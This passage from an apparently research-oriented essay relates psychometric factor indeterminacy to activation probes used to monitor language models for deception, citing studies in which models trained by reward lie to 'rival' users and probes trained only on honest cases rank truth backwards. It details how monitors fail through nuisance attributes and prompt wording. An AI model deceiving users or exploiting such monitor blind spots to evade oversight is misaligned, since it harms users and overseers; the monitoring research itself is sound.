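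|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 39% |
| 15 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 27% |
| 30 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 20% |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 11% |
| 300 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 6% |

The school will never set 300 papers, but McDonald's argument only requires that we can imagine them. Anna's average mark on the six papers is 0.75, and her average over the whole domain is a definite but unknown number. In the example, the difference between a pupil's two averages has a standard deviation of 0.35. If the differences are normally distributed, the teachers can give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.06 to 1.44 for her domain average. McDonald insists that an error of measurement makes sense only when what is being measured is clearly defined, and the domain provides that definition.

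Mulaik and McDonald (1978), in *The Effect of Additional Variables on Factor Indeterminacy*, found that adding tests may not remove the indeterminacy. Even an infinite sequence of further tests that fits the original factor model perfectly can fail to determine a unique factor for the original tests, because another infinite sequence may determine a different factor.

Anna's two lists show how this can happen. Suppose the school writes new papers on which each pupil's mark is half their score on the list where Anna has 1.87, plus fresh noise. The new papers correlate at 0.25 with one another and with the original six, so all the papers fit one factor with loadings of 0.5. As the school adds papers, the noise averages out and the results converge on that list. The school could equally have written papers that depend on the mirror-image list, where Anna has 0.13. Those papers would also fit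 perfectly with the original six, but the results would converge on the mirror-image list.

One series might consist of short, timed problems and the other of long, untimed ones. A school that used only one series would find nothing wrong. If it combined them, it would find that papers from different series correlate at only 0.08 instead of 0.25, and the single-factor model would not fit.

Mulaik and McDonald also state that the factor of a whole infinite sequence is unique. McDonald can therefore reply that the teachers must decide which domain they mean before they ask for anyone's score. On this account, "mathematical ability" was indeterminate partly because the teachers had not fully defined it, and they could do so by describing the questions that belong to it. This seems to be the most useful idea in the dispute because it gives people a way to address the problem.

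It also has practical limits, which McDonald discusses. A test on the keys of Beethoven's symphonies can have only nine questions, though Haydn's 104 symphonies may provide enough to treat the supply as infinite. Even where questions are plentiful, the ones people write are not a random sample. McDonald suspects that people usually write the best questions first, and that later ones belong less clearly to the domain and begin to fall into separate groups.

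Guttman conjectured that 10 to 15 variables would closely approximate an infinite domain. Whether they do depends heavily on the loadings. With 15 variables, the minimum correlation between two sets of factor scores that fit the model equally well is only 0.67 when the loadings are all 0.5, but 0.93 when they are all 0.8.

Steiger's more basic complaint is that nobody has explained how to define an infinite domain without circularity. If the domain consists of all the papers that measure mathematical ability, the teachers need to know what mathematical ability is before they can say which papers belong. Defining the domain by its content, such as "problems in school algebra", avoids the circularity but doesn't guarantee that all the problems share a single factor.

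Mulaik suggested in 1990 that researchers could make progress by adding new tests in a series of studies and checking whether the earlier factors held up. Steiger saw little value in this, because even factors that hold up are determined only as well as the largest study determines them, and the usual formula still gives the remaining indeterminacy. If the factors don't hold up, researchers can blame the choice of tests, a change in the people tested or bad luck in sampling, and most of these explanations can't be checked.

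Steiger is right that planning to add tests does not make today's scores more determinate, but researchers can still learn something by following Mulaik's procedure and adding them. A school that added exam papers of both kinds would discover that it had been using one name for two abilities, which it could not have learned from the original six papers.

Peeters recently generalized the infinite-domain argument mathematically. If the number of factors stays finite, each factor affects a fixed share of the tests, and the loadings don't shrink towards zero, then all the forms of indeterminacy that Peeters describes disappear as the number of tests grows to infinity, though some indeterminacy remains at any finite number. Peeters therefore doubts that factor analysis suits traditional questionnaires and recommends it for data with hundreds or thousands of variables.

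Peeters draws a "pragmatist-realist" position from this. When a factor model adequately describes how the data arose, and the scores are nearly determinate, researchers are justified in believing that the latent quantity is real, even if they cannot describe it in ordinary language. A researcher with enough good tests could then say that a person stands at a definite place on a real dimension, but this alone would not justify calling the dimension "mathematical ability". The problem that Mulaik and McDonald found would also remain, because a different large set of tests might work equally well and place the same person elsewhere.

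### Scores with no hidden part

The teachers could also give up on hidden quantities and score pupils on something computable. The encyclopedia entry *Factor Analysis* (2004) lists several methods of this kind besides principal component analysis, and Schönemann and Steiger developed a general version in 1976. As Steiger explains, the analyst chooses weights, uses them to compute a score called a component, and then works out how strongly each test depends on that score.

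Equal weights are the obvious choice for the six exam papers, and they also give the first principal component, which is the total mark rescaled to a variance of 1. Anna scores 1.22 and Ben scores 0.61. No alternative set of scores reverses their order, and there is no posterior distribution, because the marks determine the score exactly.

A drawback of the component, as of any weighted sum of the marks, is that the remainders are correlated. After the teachers subtract the part of each mark that the component predicts, the six remainders add up to zero for every pupil, so if Anna does better than predicted in geometry, she must do worse than predicted in at least one other subject. The correlation between any two remainders is −0.2. Johnson regards the two methods as mathematically similar but different in purpose, because a factor has to go beyond the observed data and a component cannot.

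In the house-fire example, a weighted sum of fire engines and repair costs is a definite number, but it is not the size of the fire. If the fire brigade started sending twice as many engines, the sum would rise even though the fires stayed the same. Similarly, Anna's total would rise if someone coached her on the particular questions in the geometry paper, even if she learned no other mathematics.

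Defenders of components can reply that many users never needed the hidden quantity. One of the reasons Steiger lists for doing factor analysis is to reduce many measurements to a few, which a component does well. A component also has a definite relationship with any variable outside the battery. The correlation between mathematical ability and physics could lie anywhere from −0.10 to 0.90, but the correlation between the total mark and physics is 0.49, which the school can check.

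A teacher who uses the total can say exactly where Anna ranks and how earlier pupils with similar totals did in physics. If those pupils did well, that may be enough for the school to offer her a place on a physics course. The teacher should not say that Anna got the place because she has more mathematical ability than Ben, since the total does not show that. If the school drops the geometry paper next year, the new total will be just as exact, but it will measure something slightly different, and some pupils' rankings may change.

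## Whether the problem applies to neural activations

A monitor's reading is a weighted sum of numbers that anyone with access to the model can record, so it resembles Anna's total mark more than her mathematical ability. The refund reply scores 1.6, and no rival list gives it a different score. If indeterminacy is a problem for monitors, it must arise when we infer from that score that the reply is deceptive.

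### The argument and the objections to it

Psychometricians and probe researchers have each supplied parts of a case against taking that step. Put together, it has three premises:

1. A reading informs an operator about a particular case only if it stands for a definite quantity.
2. The data that validate a monitor fit several different quantities.
3. Those quantities differ on the cases that matter.

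If all three are true, the operator can't tell from the reading alone whether a reply that matters is deceptive.

A score doesn't need to measure a definite quantity for every use, but it does if an operator wants to rely on it for kinds of cases that people haven't checked. Suppose the company had investigated 100 earlier replies with scores near 1.6 and found that 83 were deceptive. A new reply that resembled those 100 and had a similar score would deserve attention whatever the score measured, just as the school can use total marks to fill a physics course. The earlier results wouldn't help with a new kind of reply. The company would also have needed a definite concept of deception to decide which of the 100 were deceptive.

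A repeatable measurement does not necessarily measure a definite quantity. Several research groups have looked for a direction in activations that indicates whether a model detects that it is being tested. They take the average activations on prompts that announce an evaluation and subtract the average on prompts that look like ordinary use. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six wordings of each kind and combined them into 36 pairs, keeping the task text identical. Two directions built from the same pair of wordings on different tasks were almost parallel, with a cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had a cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68°. Each pair therefore gave a highly repeatable direction, but different pairs gave different directions for the same concept.

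Noël also estimated how reliably one could compare four models using the resulting scores, on a scale where 1 is perfect. With one pair of wordings, the estimate was 0.018. Adding unlimited test items would raise it only to 0.021, while adding unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541. These figures apply to scores for whole models, not single replies. Noël leaves open whether models represent being tested.

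The main objection to the second premise comes from psychometrics. McDonald (1974), in *The Measurement of Factor Indeterminacy*, argued that a factor is uniquely defined but numerically indeterminate. On this view, the exam marks fit one quantity with unknown values rather than many quantities. McDonald concluded that Guttman's minimum correlation conflicts with the probability theory behind the factor model, and that the older measures of indeterminacy are no reason for concern.

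Even if McDonald is right about exams, probe researchers can name two separately defined quantities and show that both fit the same labels. Klein (2026) gives a simple case in *Decodability Is Not Validity*. Let *T* be 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 if it doesn't, and let *N* be defined the same way for the food. One score equals *T*, and another equals *T* + 0.5*N*. The second score is 0 or 0.5 for reviews that don't praise the service and 1 or 1.5 for reviews that do, so both scores have an AUROC of 1. Only the second also depends on whether the review praises the food. Klein calls praise for the food a nuisance attribute, a property that is distinct from the target but may be correlated with it.

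In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a game in which the two quantities differ more. The system prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In every ally trial the true bit and the prescribed answer are identical, so a probe trained only on ally trials fits both. Whether validation data fit more than one quantity therefore depends on which trials they include, and a researcher can separate these two by adding rival trials.

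These quantities may not differ where it matters. A version of deception that depends partly on coin tosses is no practical concern, and two sensible versions might agree on nearly every real reply. But developers want monitors for cases that their labelled data may not resemble. Jayabahu notes that probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions do well on strategic deception, but that a model that learned to deceive because deception earned rewards is a harder case. According to *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026), D'Amour and colleagues showed that one training procedure can produce predictors that are equally accurate on held-out data but behave differently under stress tests.

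In Jayabahu's game, one probe for Llama-3.1-8B was fitted on ally trials under the system prompt in use, and another was fitted under a reference prompt and reused unchanged. Both classified every held-out ally trial correctly. On the same rival trials, the first probe had an AUROC of 0.080 as a truth detector, ranking most pairs backwards, while the second had an AUROC of 0.986, ranking nearly all of them correctly. This was the largest gap among 14 prompts, and for some prompts the two probes agreed closely. The argument therefore works against some monitors but not others, and an operator can't tell from a good validation score which kind they have.

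### Four problems that people run together

Different faults can leave a reading open to more than one interpretation, and they need different remedies:

| Problem | What remains open | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Indeterminate latent scores | Part of each case's latent score, even when the factor model is exactly right | Observed variables that predict the latent variable almost completely |
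| Unfixed axes | The coordinates in which to express activations or factors | A convention, or a formula for converting between coordinates |
| Equally accurate probes that disagree | Which weights to use | Labelled cases on which the probes disagree |
| Labels with two meanings | Which property the score stands for | Labelled cases on which the properties differ |

Only the indeterminacy of latent scores is Guttman's problem. It arises because a latent variable contains something that the observed variables don't. A probe can have the other faults even if no one assumes there is a latent variable.

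A probe can give each text the same score even if the activation axes are not fixed. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) shows that if two models give identical output scores for every input, then under standard conditions an invertible affine map (a linear change of coordinates plus a shift) converts one model's final-layer activations into the other's. A probe for one model can therefore be converted into a probe for the other that has different weights but gives every text the same score. For example, if the refund reply's first activation doubles from 0.8 to 1.6 and the probe's weight on it halves from 1.5 to 0.75, the score is unchanged at 1.6. The result covers the final layer, but many monitors read a middle layer.

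Probes that disagree are more troublesome. If the first and third activations were equal in every reply the company labelled, the weights (1.5, 0.5, 1.0) and (2.5, 0.5, 0) would give identical scores on all of those replies. In the refund reply, however, those activations are 0.8 and 2.0. The original weights give it a score of 1.6, while the alternative weights give it 2.0 − 0.6 + 0 − 1.0 = 0.4. With a threshold of 1.2, one probe flags the reply and the other doesn't. The company would still have to choose between them even if everyone agreed on what "deceptive" means. Statisticians call the existence of many equally good models the Rashomon effect, a name that goes back to Leo Breiman.

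Jayabahu calls complete agreement between two properties on the training data "perfect aliasing", and points out that it makes the meaning of the score ambiguous, not the numerical fit. There may be a single best probe, but its weights don't settle which property the score measures. On ally trials, the prescribed answer is the truth, so training a probe to detect either one is the same calculation. The prescribed answer to a rival is the opposite of the truth, so on rival trials the probe's AUROC for the truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer must add up to 1.

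A probe can fail even when the information is still in the model's activations, so its failure alone doesn't show that the model has stopped representing the truth. Jayabahu used reward to train a Gemma-2-9B model until it answered falsely on every rival trial in the evaluation. At the final layer, the probe trained on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 for truth, while a probe trained on both ally and rival trials reached 1.000 on the same held-out activations. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, so separating the labels may not explain the whole improvement. And since the prompt states the bit, it may be reading a retained copy of the prompt.

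### Exact but perhaps not deception

The company could try to settle the matter by defining its terms, but each way of doing so has a cost.

If the company defines "deception" as a particular function of the activations, such as *w·h + b*, every reply has an exact score. Guttman's construction doesn't apply, because the score contains no hidden part. But the score may not measure deception in the sense that worries people. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) evaluates eight earlier probes and observes that developers present some of them as deception probes, although they are effectively trained to detect lies. A model can deceive a customer without lying, for instance by truthfully saying that no refund is available today when one will be available tomorrow.

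A defender might answer that the function isn't arbitrary, because the model itself uses that direction to represent deception. This would be a good reply if someone could show it was true. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records the objection that correlations are easy to find and don't guarantee that a system represents a specific state of affairs. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes the difficulty as explaining what makes a representation stand for cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things.

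*The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, goes further, arguing that a feature's meaning is its use in the network, which may vary with context. It describes features in small models that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural in one circuit, but looked more specialised judging by the texts that activated them most. The essay also suggests, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that a system can know something without representing it explicitly. For example, a chess program may move knights correctly through a collection of heuristics, with no single feature for the rule. If a model's deception works the same way, there may be no single direction for a probe to find.

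Alternatively, the company could treat deception as a latent variable that the activations only indicate. Social scientists usually treat the things they study this way, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). The score can then be wrong about deception, which is desirable in a measurement. But the activations now play the same role as the exam papers, so indeterminacy can return. Unless the activations predict the latent variable perfectly, many sets of deception scores will fit the same factor model.

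The problem need not apply in its worst form. If the company can define deception without mentioning the factor model, its uncertainty is about a fact, and better evidence would reduce it. The company is then like an analyst who infers the size of a fire from the number of fire engines.

Language models also differ from pupils in a way that favours the monitor, because a complete record of a model's activations includes everything the model computed, whereas a pupil's ability may include things that never show up in the six papers. Any property that depends only on the computation must therefore be a function of that record, though perhaps a complicated one that nobody has found. This does not apply to properties that depend on the outside world, such as whether a refund was actually available. Monitors also do not read the complete record, and typically take a weighted sum of the activations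 in one layer.

### The appeal to thousands of coordinates

The best hope of escaping indeterminacy is the large number of activations. The school had six papers, while one layer of a language model may give 4,096 numbers, or coordinates, for each token. If every coordinate carries a little information about deception, together they might determine the deception score almost completely.

Peeters's limit theorem makes this precise. With one factor and uncorrelated residuals, determinacy is *S*/(1 + *S*), as it was for the exam papers, so the undetermined share shrinks to zero if *S* grows without limit. Each variable adds *λ²/(1 − λ²)* to *S*, which is the square of its precision-weighted loading (the loading divided by the standard deviation of the residual). Peeters proves a general version for several factors and correlated residuals, under these main conditions:

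- The factor model holds however many variables there are, with a fixed, finite number of factors that is less than half the number of variables.
- No factor's column of loadings is a weighted sum of the other factors' columns. In matrix terms, Λ has full rank.
- Each factor affects a fixed fraction of the variables.
- The precision-weighted loadings that aren't zero stay above some positive minimum in size.

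Peeters regards the requirement of a positive minimum as mild. The loadings can be small as long as there are enough of them, so weak signals spread over many variables suffice.

The effect is impressive. If each coordinate has a loading of only 0.1, the concept accounts for just 1% of its variance. Six such coordinates would give a determinacy of 0.06. With 4,096 of them, *S* is 4,096 × 0.01/0.99 = 41.4, and

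*ρ² = 41.4/42.4 = 0.976*

The minimum correlation between two valid lists of scores is 0.95. If scores are normally distributed, two such lists could put about 10% of pairs of replies in opposite orders, compared with 39% of pairs of pupils for the six papers. *How does the elimination of group mean-differences affect factor score determinacy?* (2023) suggests 80% or 90% of shared variance as a reasonable benchmark for predicted scores, and these coordinates are well above both levels.

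However, the number of coordinates matters less than it seems to. An analyst could rotate the axes, without losing any information, so that one coordinate equals 6.4*ξ* plus noise with a variance of 0.99. That coordinate alone would give the same determinacy of 0.976, and the other 4,095 would add nothing. The concept is well determined because it accounts for nearly all the variance along one direction. It does so because the residuals are independent and average out, whereas a property shared by all the coordinates would not average out.

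### A nuisance that every coordinate shares

A small example shows what such a property does. It does not come from Peeters or the probing literature, but the algebra is easy to check. Let *ξ* be how deceptive a reply is and *η* (eta) how unwelcome it is to the customer. Both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and they are uncorrelated. Suppose every coordinate contains them in the same proportion:

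*xⱼ = 0.1(ξ + 0.5η) + eⱼ*

The residuals *eⱼ* are uncorrelated with one another and with both properties. Each has variance 0.9875, so that each coordinate has variance 1.

The blend, *B = ξ + 0.5η*, has variance 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 and covariance 1 with deception. The squared correlation between deception and the blend is therefore 1/1.25, or 0.8. The coordinates share only *B*, so they can help predict deception only by helping predict *B*.

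They predict *B* very well. It accounts for 0.01 × 1.25 = 0.0125 of the variance in each coordinate, which makes *S* equal to 4,096 × 0.0125/0.9875 = 51.8. The determinacy of *B* is 51.8/52.8, or 0.981. For deception it is

*ρ² = 0.8 × 0.981 = 0.785*

Adding coordinates can raise the 0.981 towards 1 but can't change the 0.8, so 0.8 is a ceiling. At 4,096 coordinates, the correlation between two valid lists of deception scores could be as low as 0.57. Assuming normal distributions, the lists could then order 31% of pairs differently. With infinitely many coordinates, they could still order 30% differently.

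Suppose the coordinates show that *B* is 1.5 for a single reply. The reply might have a deception score of 1.5 and average unwelcomeness, or it might have a deception score of 0.5 and be very unwelcome, with *η* at 2. An honest refusal could therefore look like a smooth lie. No choice of weights would separate them, because every weighted sum of the coordinates contains deception and unwelcomeness in the ratio of two to one.

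Standard checks would not reveal this. If an analyst fitted a factor model to these coordinates, one factor with loadings of 0.112 would fit perfectly and have a determinacy of 0.98, which would be the correct figure for the blend.

The example does not contradict Peeters's theorem, because it breaks one of the theorem's conditions. If deception and unwelcomeness are two factors, every loading on deception is 0.1 and every loading on unwelcomeness is 0.05. One column of Λ is then twice the other, so Λ has rank 1, but the theorem requires rank 2.

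An analyst could try to restore the rank by keeping deception as the only factor and moving unwelcomeness into the residuals. The residuals are then correlated, and the precision-weighted loadings have to allow for that. With *p* coordinates, each one is

*0.1/√(0.9875 + 0.0025p)*

This is about 0.1 for six coordinates and 0.03 for 4,096, and it keeps falling towards zero, so it has no positive minimum. The sum of the squares approaches 0.01/0.0025 = 4 instead of growing without limit. The determinacy therefore approaches 4/5, the same ceiling as before.

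Econometricians have met this difficulty in large collections of financial data. *Approximate Factor Models with Strongly Correlated Idiosyncratic Errors* (2019) describes a standard assumption that the variance of the residuals along any direction stays bounded as analysts add variables. *An Overview on the Estimation of Large Covariance and Precision Matrices* (2015) gives the intuition that information accumulates about the common factors, but not about the residuals, as the number of variables grows. But information about a shared nuisance accumulates as fast as information about the concept.

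The ceiling applies to weighted sums, and it can be less serious for a yes-or-no concept. Suppose *ξ* and *η* are each either 1 or −1. The blend is then 0.5 or 1.5 for deceptive replies and −0.5 or −1.5 for honest ones, so a threshold at zero separates them perfectly. As in Klein's restaurant example, the AUROC is perfect even though the score is contaminated. The threshold works only while the nuisance stays within its usual range. An honest reply with *η* at 3 would have a blend of −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, and the monitor would flag it. If both properties are normally distributed, no function of the coordinates can exceed the ceiling.

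### Whether real layers meet the conditions

An exactly fixed proportion is an extreme case. Klein found that the directions for service and food opinions in restaurant reviews had cosines between 0.65 and 0.83, so they overlapped heavily but did not coincide. But real layers may depart from Peeters's conditions in other ways.

Peeters assumes a limited number of factors, fewer than 2,048 for a layer of 4,096 coordinates. Many interpretability researchers think that networks represent far more properties. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small networks can store more features than they have neurons, an arrangement called superposition. Only 4,096 directions can be mutually perpendicular in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so additional features must overlap with others. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that a single linear map can recover every combination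 of nonzero features only if the width grows nearly as the square of their number. A nonlinear decoder can suppress the interference when few features are active, but it also shrinks their values. Peeters allows the number of factors to grow as long as it remains finite and each new factor affects enough variables, but this does not extend to a layer with more features than coordinates.

An operator also cannot keep adding coordinates in the way the theorem assumes, because a layer has a fixed width and a wider model is a different model. The operator could read more layers, but Mulaik and McDonald showed that different sequences of added variables can determine different factors for the same original variables. Early layers might determine one quantity almost perfectly and late layers another, with both quantities fitting the operator's original coordinates.

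More coordinates do help when the proportions vary. Suppose half the coordinates contain *ξ* + 0.25*η* and the other half contain *ξ* + 0.75*η*, each multiplied by 0.1. No coordinate measures deception alone, but a probe can take one and a half times the first blend and subtract half of the second. The unwelcomeness cancels (0.375*η* − 0.375*η*) and deception remains. The subtraction amplifies the noise, so the probe needs more coordinates than it would without the nuisance:

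| Coordinates | Determinacy with no nuisance | With the nuisance in fixed proportion | With the nuisance in varying proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| 4,096 | 0.976 | 0.785 | 0.914 |
| 65,536 | 0.998 | 0.799 | 0.993 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |

The figures in the last column depend on someone already knowing which axis represents deception. The coordinates alone identify only the plane that contains deception and unwelcomeness. An analyst can rotate the axes within that plane, and a pair of blends of the two properties would fit the correlations just as well. Labels can identify the deception axis only if the labelled replies separate the two properties. If every deceptive reply in the training data was unwelcome and every honest one was pleasant, the labels would fit deception, unwelcomeness and many mixtures of the two. The company would also need to label some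 honest refusals and some pleasant lies.

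## Probes that are equally accurate but give different readings

Jayabahu and Klein trained probes on data in which two properties overlapped, as deception and unwelcomeness might in the company's data, to see how much this changed the readings. Noël changed only the wording of the training prompts, and a fourth study changed only how the computer did its arithmetic.

### Training only on honest answers

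In Jayabahu's game with allies and rivals, the secret bit is the value of an access flag. The user who asks for it also supplies a code for the answer, such as L for 0 and K for 1, and the letters change from trial to trial. With that code and a flag of 1, the trial has these properties:

| Property | If the user is an ally | If the user is a rival |
|---|---|---|
| True value of the flag | 1 | 1 |
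| Answer the task prescribes | 1 | 0 |
| Letter for the prescribed answer | K | L |

Without the code, the model would answer with the digit itself. On ally trials that digit would match the truth, so a truth probe might only be detecting which symbol the model was about to produce. The code removes this overlap, but the truth still always matches the prescribed answer on ally trials, and fitting the probe more carefully can't separate the two there.

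For Gemma-2-9B, Jayabahu reports AUROCs of 0.006 and 1.000, each averaged over three training runs with nearly identical results. The ally-trained probe scored 0.000, 0.006 and 0.010 on rival trials, and the probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 each time.

If the model had stopped representing the flag, the AUROC should have been about 0.5. A value near zero means the score followed the flag closely but in reverse, as the prescribed answer does on rival trials.

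Reversing the probe's sign would correct its readings on the rival trials but make its readings on the ally trials wrong. The probe trained on both kinds of trial also isn't a reversed copy of it. In four models trained by reward, the cosine between the two probes' final-layer weights was between 0.53 and 0.59, whereas a reversed copy would give −1.

Results also varied by layer. The ally-trained probes that failed at the final layer had counterparts at earlier layers that ranked the rival trials perfectly. In one Gemma run, the AUROC was 0.354 at layer 26 and 0.008 at layer 27. Something about the activations determined which property a probe followed, since the labels were the same at every layer and fit more than one property.

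Aliased labels do not always lead to a bad probe. When Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B had learned to lie reliably to rivals, their probes showed the same reversal as Gemma's, with AUROCs of 0.056 and 0.023. But another Llama run and a Mistral model learned a cruder rule, giving every rival the same answer regardless of the flag. Their ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 on rival trials, but only by luck, since their training data had the same flaw.

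The probe trained on both kinds of trial had 700 examples, while the one trained only on ally trials had about 350. This difference may account for some of the first probe's advantage, but another 350 ally trials would have contained no information about which property to follow. The answers in this game were single letters, which are very different from a paragraph about refunds.

The successful probe may just have read a copy of the flag from the prompt, so Jayabahu also tried a version in which the model has to work out the flag's value. For example, the prompt says that one queue holds 74 items and another holds 21, and that the flag is 1 if the first queue is shorter. With Gemma, the probe trained on both sorts of trial did no better than chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas it could read a stated flag by layer 4. That delay is evidence against simple copying. However,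 this model had been told to deceive rather than trained to. It lied on 54.5% of rival trials and got about a quarter of its honest answers wrong. Three attempts to train models by reward on this version failed.

### Retraining the probe after each change

A developer who changes a model's system prompt may want to retrain the probe to match. Jayabahu tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with 15 versions of an instruction to lie to rivals, keeping the model's weights the same.

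Probes retrained for each version of the instruction, using only ally trials, had AUROCs on rival trials from 0.080 to 1.000. When Jayabahu trained one probe under a reference instruction and kept it for the other 14 versions, the AUROCs ranged only from 0.875 to 1.000. Two of the instructions differed only in whether they required the model to apply the rule to every rival without exception. Retrained probes scored 1.000 without this requirement and 0.080 with it, while the fixed probe scored at least 0.986 under both instructions.

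Someone tracking the retrained probes would see their scores collapse and might conclude that the stricter instruction had made the model conceal the truth. The fixed probe shows that much the same information was still there, in a form the old weights could decode. The change in the model's behaviour doesn't explain the collapse either. The model lied to rivals on 80.3% of trials under one instruction and 80.5% under another, but the retrained probes scored 0.998 under the first and 0.080 under the second.

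But a fixed probe is not always better than a retrained one. Jayabahu took a probe trained on both allies and rivals whose flag was stated, and applied it unchanged to cases where the model had to infer the flag. Its AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while probes retrained on the new task reached 1.000. When a fixed probe gets worse, the activations have probably changed in a way that affects it, whereas a retrained probe may get worse because of the retraining itself. Jayabahu recommends reporting both scores, which seems right because either one alone can mislead.

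### A service score that depends on the food

Perfect aliasing is an extreme case. Usually two properties are only correlated, as good food and good service are in restaurants. Klein proves that a probe can have a perfect AUROC and still respond to such a nuisance. The proof works for any score *T* + *αN* (service plus *α* times food) with *α* between 0 and 1, including the 0.5 in the earlier example. With *α* at 0.99, changing the opinion of the food would move the score almost as far as changing the opinion of the service, and the AUROC would still be 1.

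The proof shows that this is possible, and a little arithmetic shows why training tends to cause it. Suppose that half the training reviews praise the service, and that 90% of all the reviews have the same opinion of the food as of the service. The odds that a review praises the service are then 9 to 1 if it praises the food and 1 to 9 if it doesn't. If the activations show the food opinion clearly and the service opinion only roughly, the most accurate service probe for this data has to use both. When the food opinion changes from bad to good and all the other evidence stays the same, the probe should raise the odds of good service by a factor of 81, because that is how strongly the two opinions are linked in the training data.

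Klein measured the effect in four settings. For each, Klein trained 70 ordinary linear probes on Qwen2.5-7B and 70 on Gemma-2-9B, reading from seven layers and using several standard methods. In the training texts, the target and the nuisance agreed 90% of the time. Klein then took new texts and compared each with a version in which only the nuisance had changed. People had written the edited restaurant reviews, and a language model edited the other texts, for instance by swapping the pronouns and first name in a biography. Two language models checked the edits, and Klein used only those that both accepted.

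The shift in the score means little without a scale, so Klein divided it by the average gap between the two target classes. A shift of 1 would mean that changing the nuisance moved the score as far as changing the target usually does. These are the results for Qwen, restricted to probes that were statistically equivalent to the best one (the 90% confidence interval for the difference in AUROC had to lie within 0.01 of zero):

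| What the score is supposed to measure | What the edit changed | Equivalent probes, out of 70 | Average shift in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise for the service | Opinion of the food | 9 | 0.54 to 0.83 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 65 | 0.09 to 0.42 |
| Negative product review | Whether the writer mentions themselves | 27 | 0.11 to 0.22 |
| Negative product review | Whether the text contains a word like "not" | 45 | 0.03 to 0.12 |

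Rewriting only what a review says about the food shifts the score from one of the nine service probes by about half the distance between bad and good service, and the score from another by more than four fifths. For Gemma, the shifts ranged from 0.25 to 0.63 of that distance. Nobody could have used AUROC to pick the probe that was less affected. Across the four settings, the correlation between a probe's accuracy rank and its sensitivity to the nuisance attribute ranged from −0.61 to 0.38, so more accurate probes were not reliably less sensitive to it.

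Checking that a score responds to the concept it is named after doesn't help. When an edit changed the service opinion, the scores of all the service probes within 0.01 of the best AUROC moved by 0.84 to 1.19 of the gap. But these probes also responded to the food, to very different degrees.

The product reviews show that the training sample causes much of this. Klein selected training reviews so that each nuisance agreed with the sentiment 90% of the time, and the typical shift was 0.12 to 0.17 for self-mentions but only 0.05 to 0.06 for negations. If the probes had absorbed these nuisances because of how language normally works, negations should have caused the larger shift, because words like "not" occur in 64% of ordinary negative reviews and only 30% of positive ones. Self-mentions are about equally common in both (66% and 68%), so the probes had learned a connection between self-mentions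 and sentiment that existed only because of how Klein chose the reviews.

Klein also trained probes on balanced data, in which the target and the nuisance agreed only half the time, so neither predicted the other. This removed most of the shift. In three of the four settings, the average shift for the most accurate probes was no more than 0.08 in either direction. In the fourth, the service score on Qwen, it was between 0.02 and 0.28.

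When only the food opinion in a review changed, the score from a typical Qwen service probe with balanced training shifted by an average of 0.07, because upward and downward shifts largely cancelled out. The average size of the shifts, regardless of direction, was 0.25. Edits that only replaced neutral words with synonyms produced shifts of about 0.06, although those edits were smaller. This matters for monitoring because a probe with a small average shift may still give a particular review a noticeably different service score when only the food opinion changes.

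Probes trained on balanced data can also have a lower AUROC. On Qwen, the best AUROC for service was 0.966 for the unbalanced probes and 0.924 for the balanced ones. Klein tested each on data with the same mix as its training data, so the unbalanced probes could use the food opinion to help predict the service opinion, which usually worked in that test. A company that chose between the two by AUROC would pick the more contaminated probe.

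A company with only unbalanced data can choose the probe that does best on the cases where target and nuisance disagree, such as reviews that praise the food and criticise the service. This reduced the shift by 0.02 to 0.15 in the three settings where the usual choice had been sensitive, and lowered average AUROC by at most 0.012. Klein reduced the shift further by also including probes from which the main nuisance directions had been removed. The shift for the surgeon score on Qwen then fell from 0.22 to 0.03. The shift for the service score fell from 0.69 to 0.34, which is still a third of the gap.

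All these remedies require someone to name the nuisance. Klein tested one nuisance at a time and can't say what else the probes were responding to. Agreement between the two language models that checked the edits was only poor to moderate, and only nine service probes on Qwen and eight on Gemma passed the strict test of equivalence. The results are for linear probes on two fairly small models. Still, the unbalanced mix was realistic, since 85% of surgeons in the original biographies are men and 91% of nurses are women.

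### How much of a score is due to the wording

Noël's 36 pairs of prompts were meant to express the same contrast, but directions from different pairs had a cosine similarity of only 0.37. To work out how this affects comparisons between models, Noël used generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced in the 1960s for exams and similar assessments.

The theory starts from the fact that a mark depends on more than the person who gets it. Suppose several examiners each mark every pupil's essay. The marks vary partly because the pupils differ, which is what the school wants to measure. They also vary because some examiners are strict with everybody and because examiners disagree about which essays are better. The rest of the variation is unexplained. In the theory's terms, the pupils are the object of measurement and the examiners are a facet, meaning a condition that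 the school could have chosen differently. A school that only wants to rank its pupils can ignore strictness, because a strict examiner lowers all the marks equally, but it can't ignore disagreements about which essays are better.

Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, applies this to language models that mark students' writing, treating the prompt, the model and the repeated run as facets. A researcher first estimates how much variance each source contributes, then calculates how reliable the scores would be with more prompts, models or runs. Kishore points out that repeating one prompt on one model can show only how much the runs differ. Any peculiarity of that prompt is the same in every run, so it looks like part of what the researcher wanted to measure.

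In Noël's study, the models are the object of measurement and the facets are the prompt wordings and the test items. Each model's score is how well the direction separates test items from ordinary requests at the best layer. Only 0.8% of the variance in these scores was due to the model. With *k* pairs of wordings and *n* sets of items, the reliability of a ranking of models is

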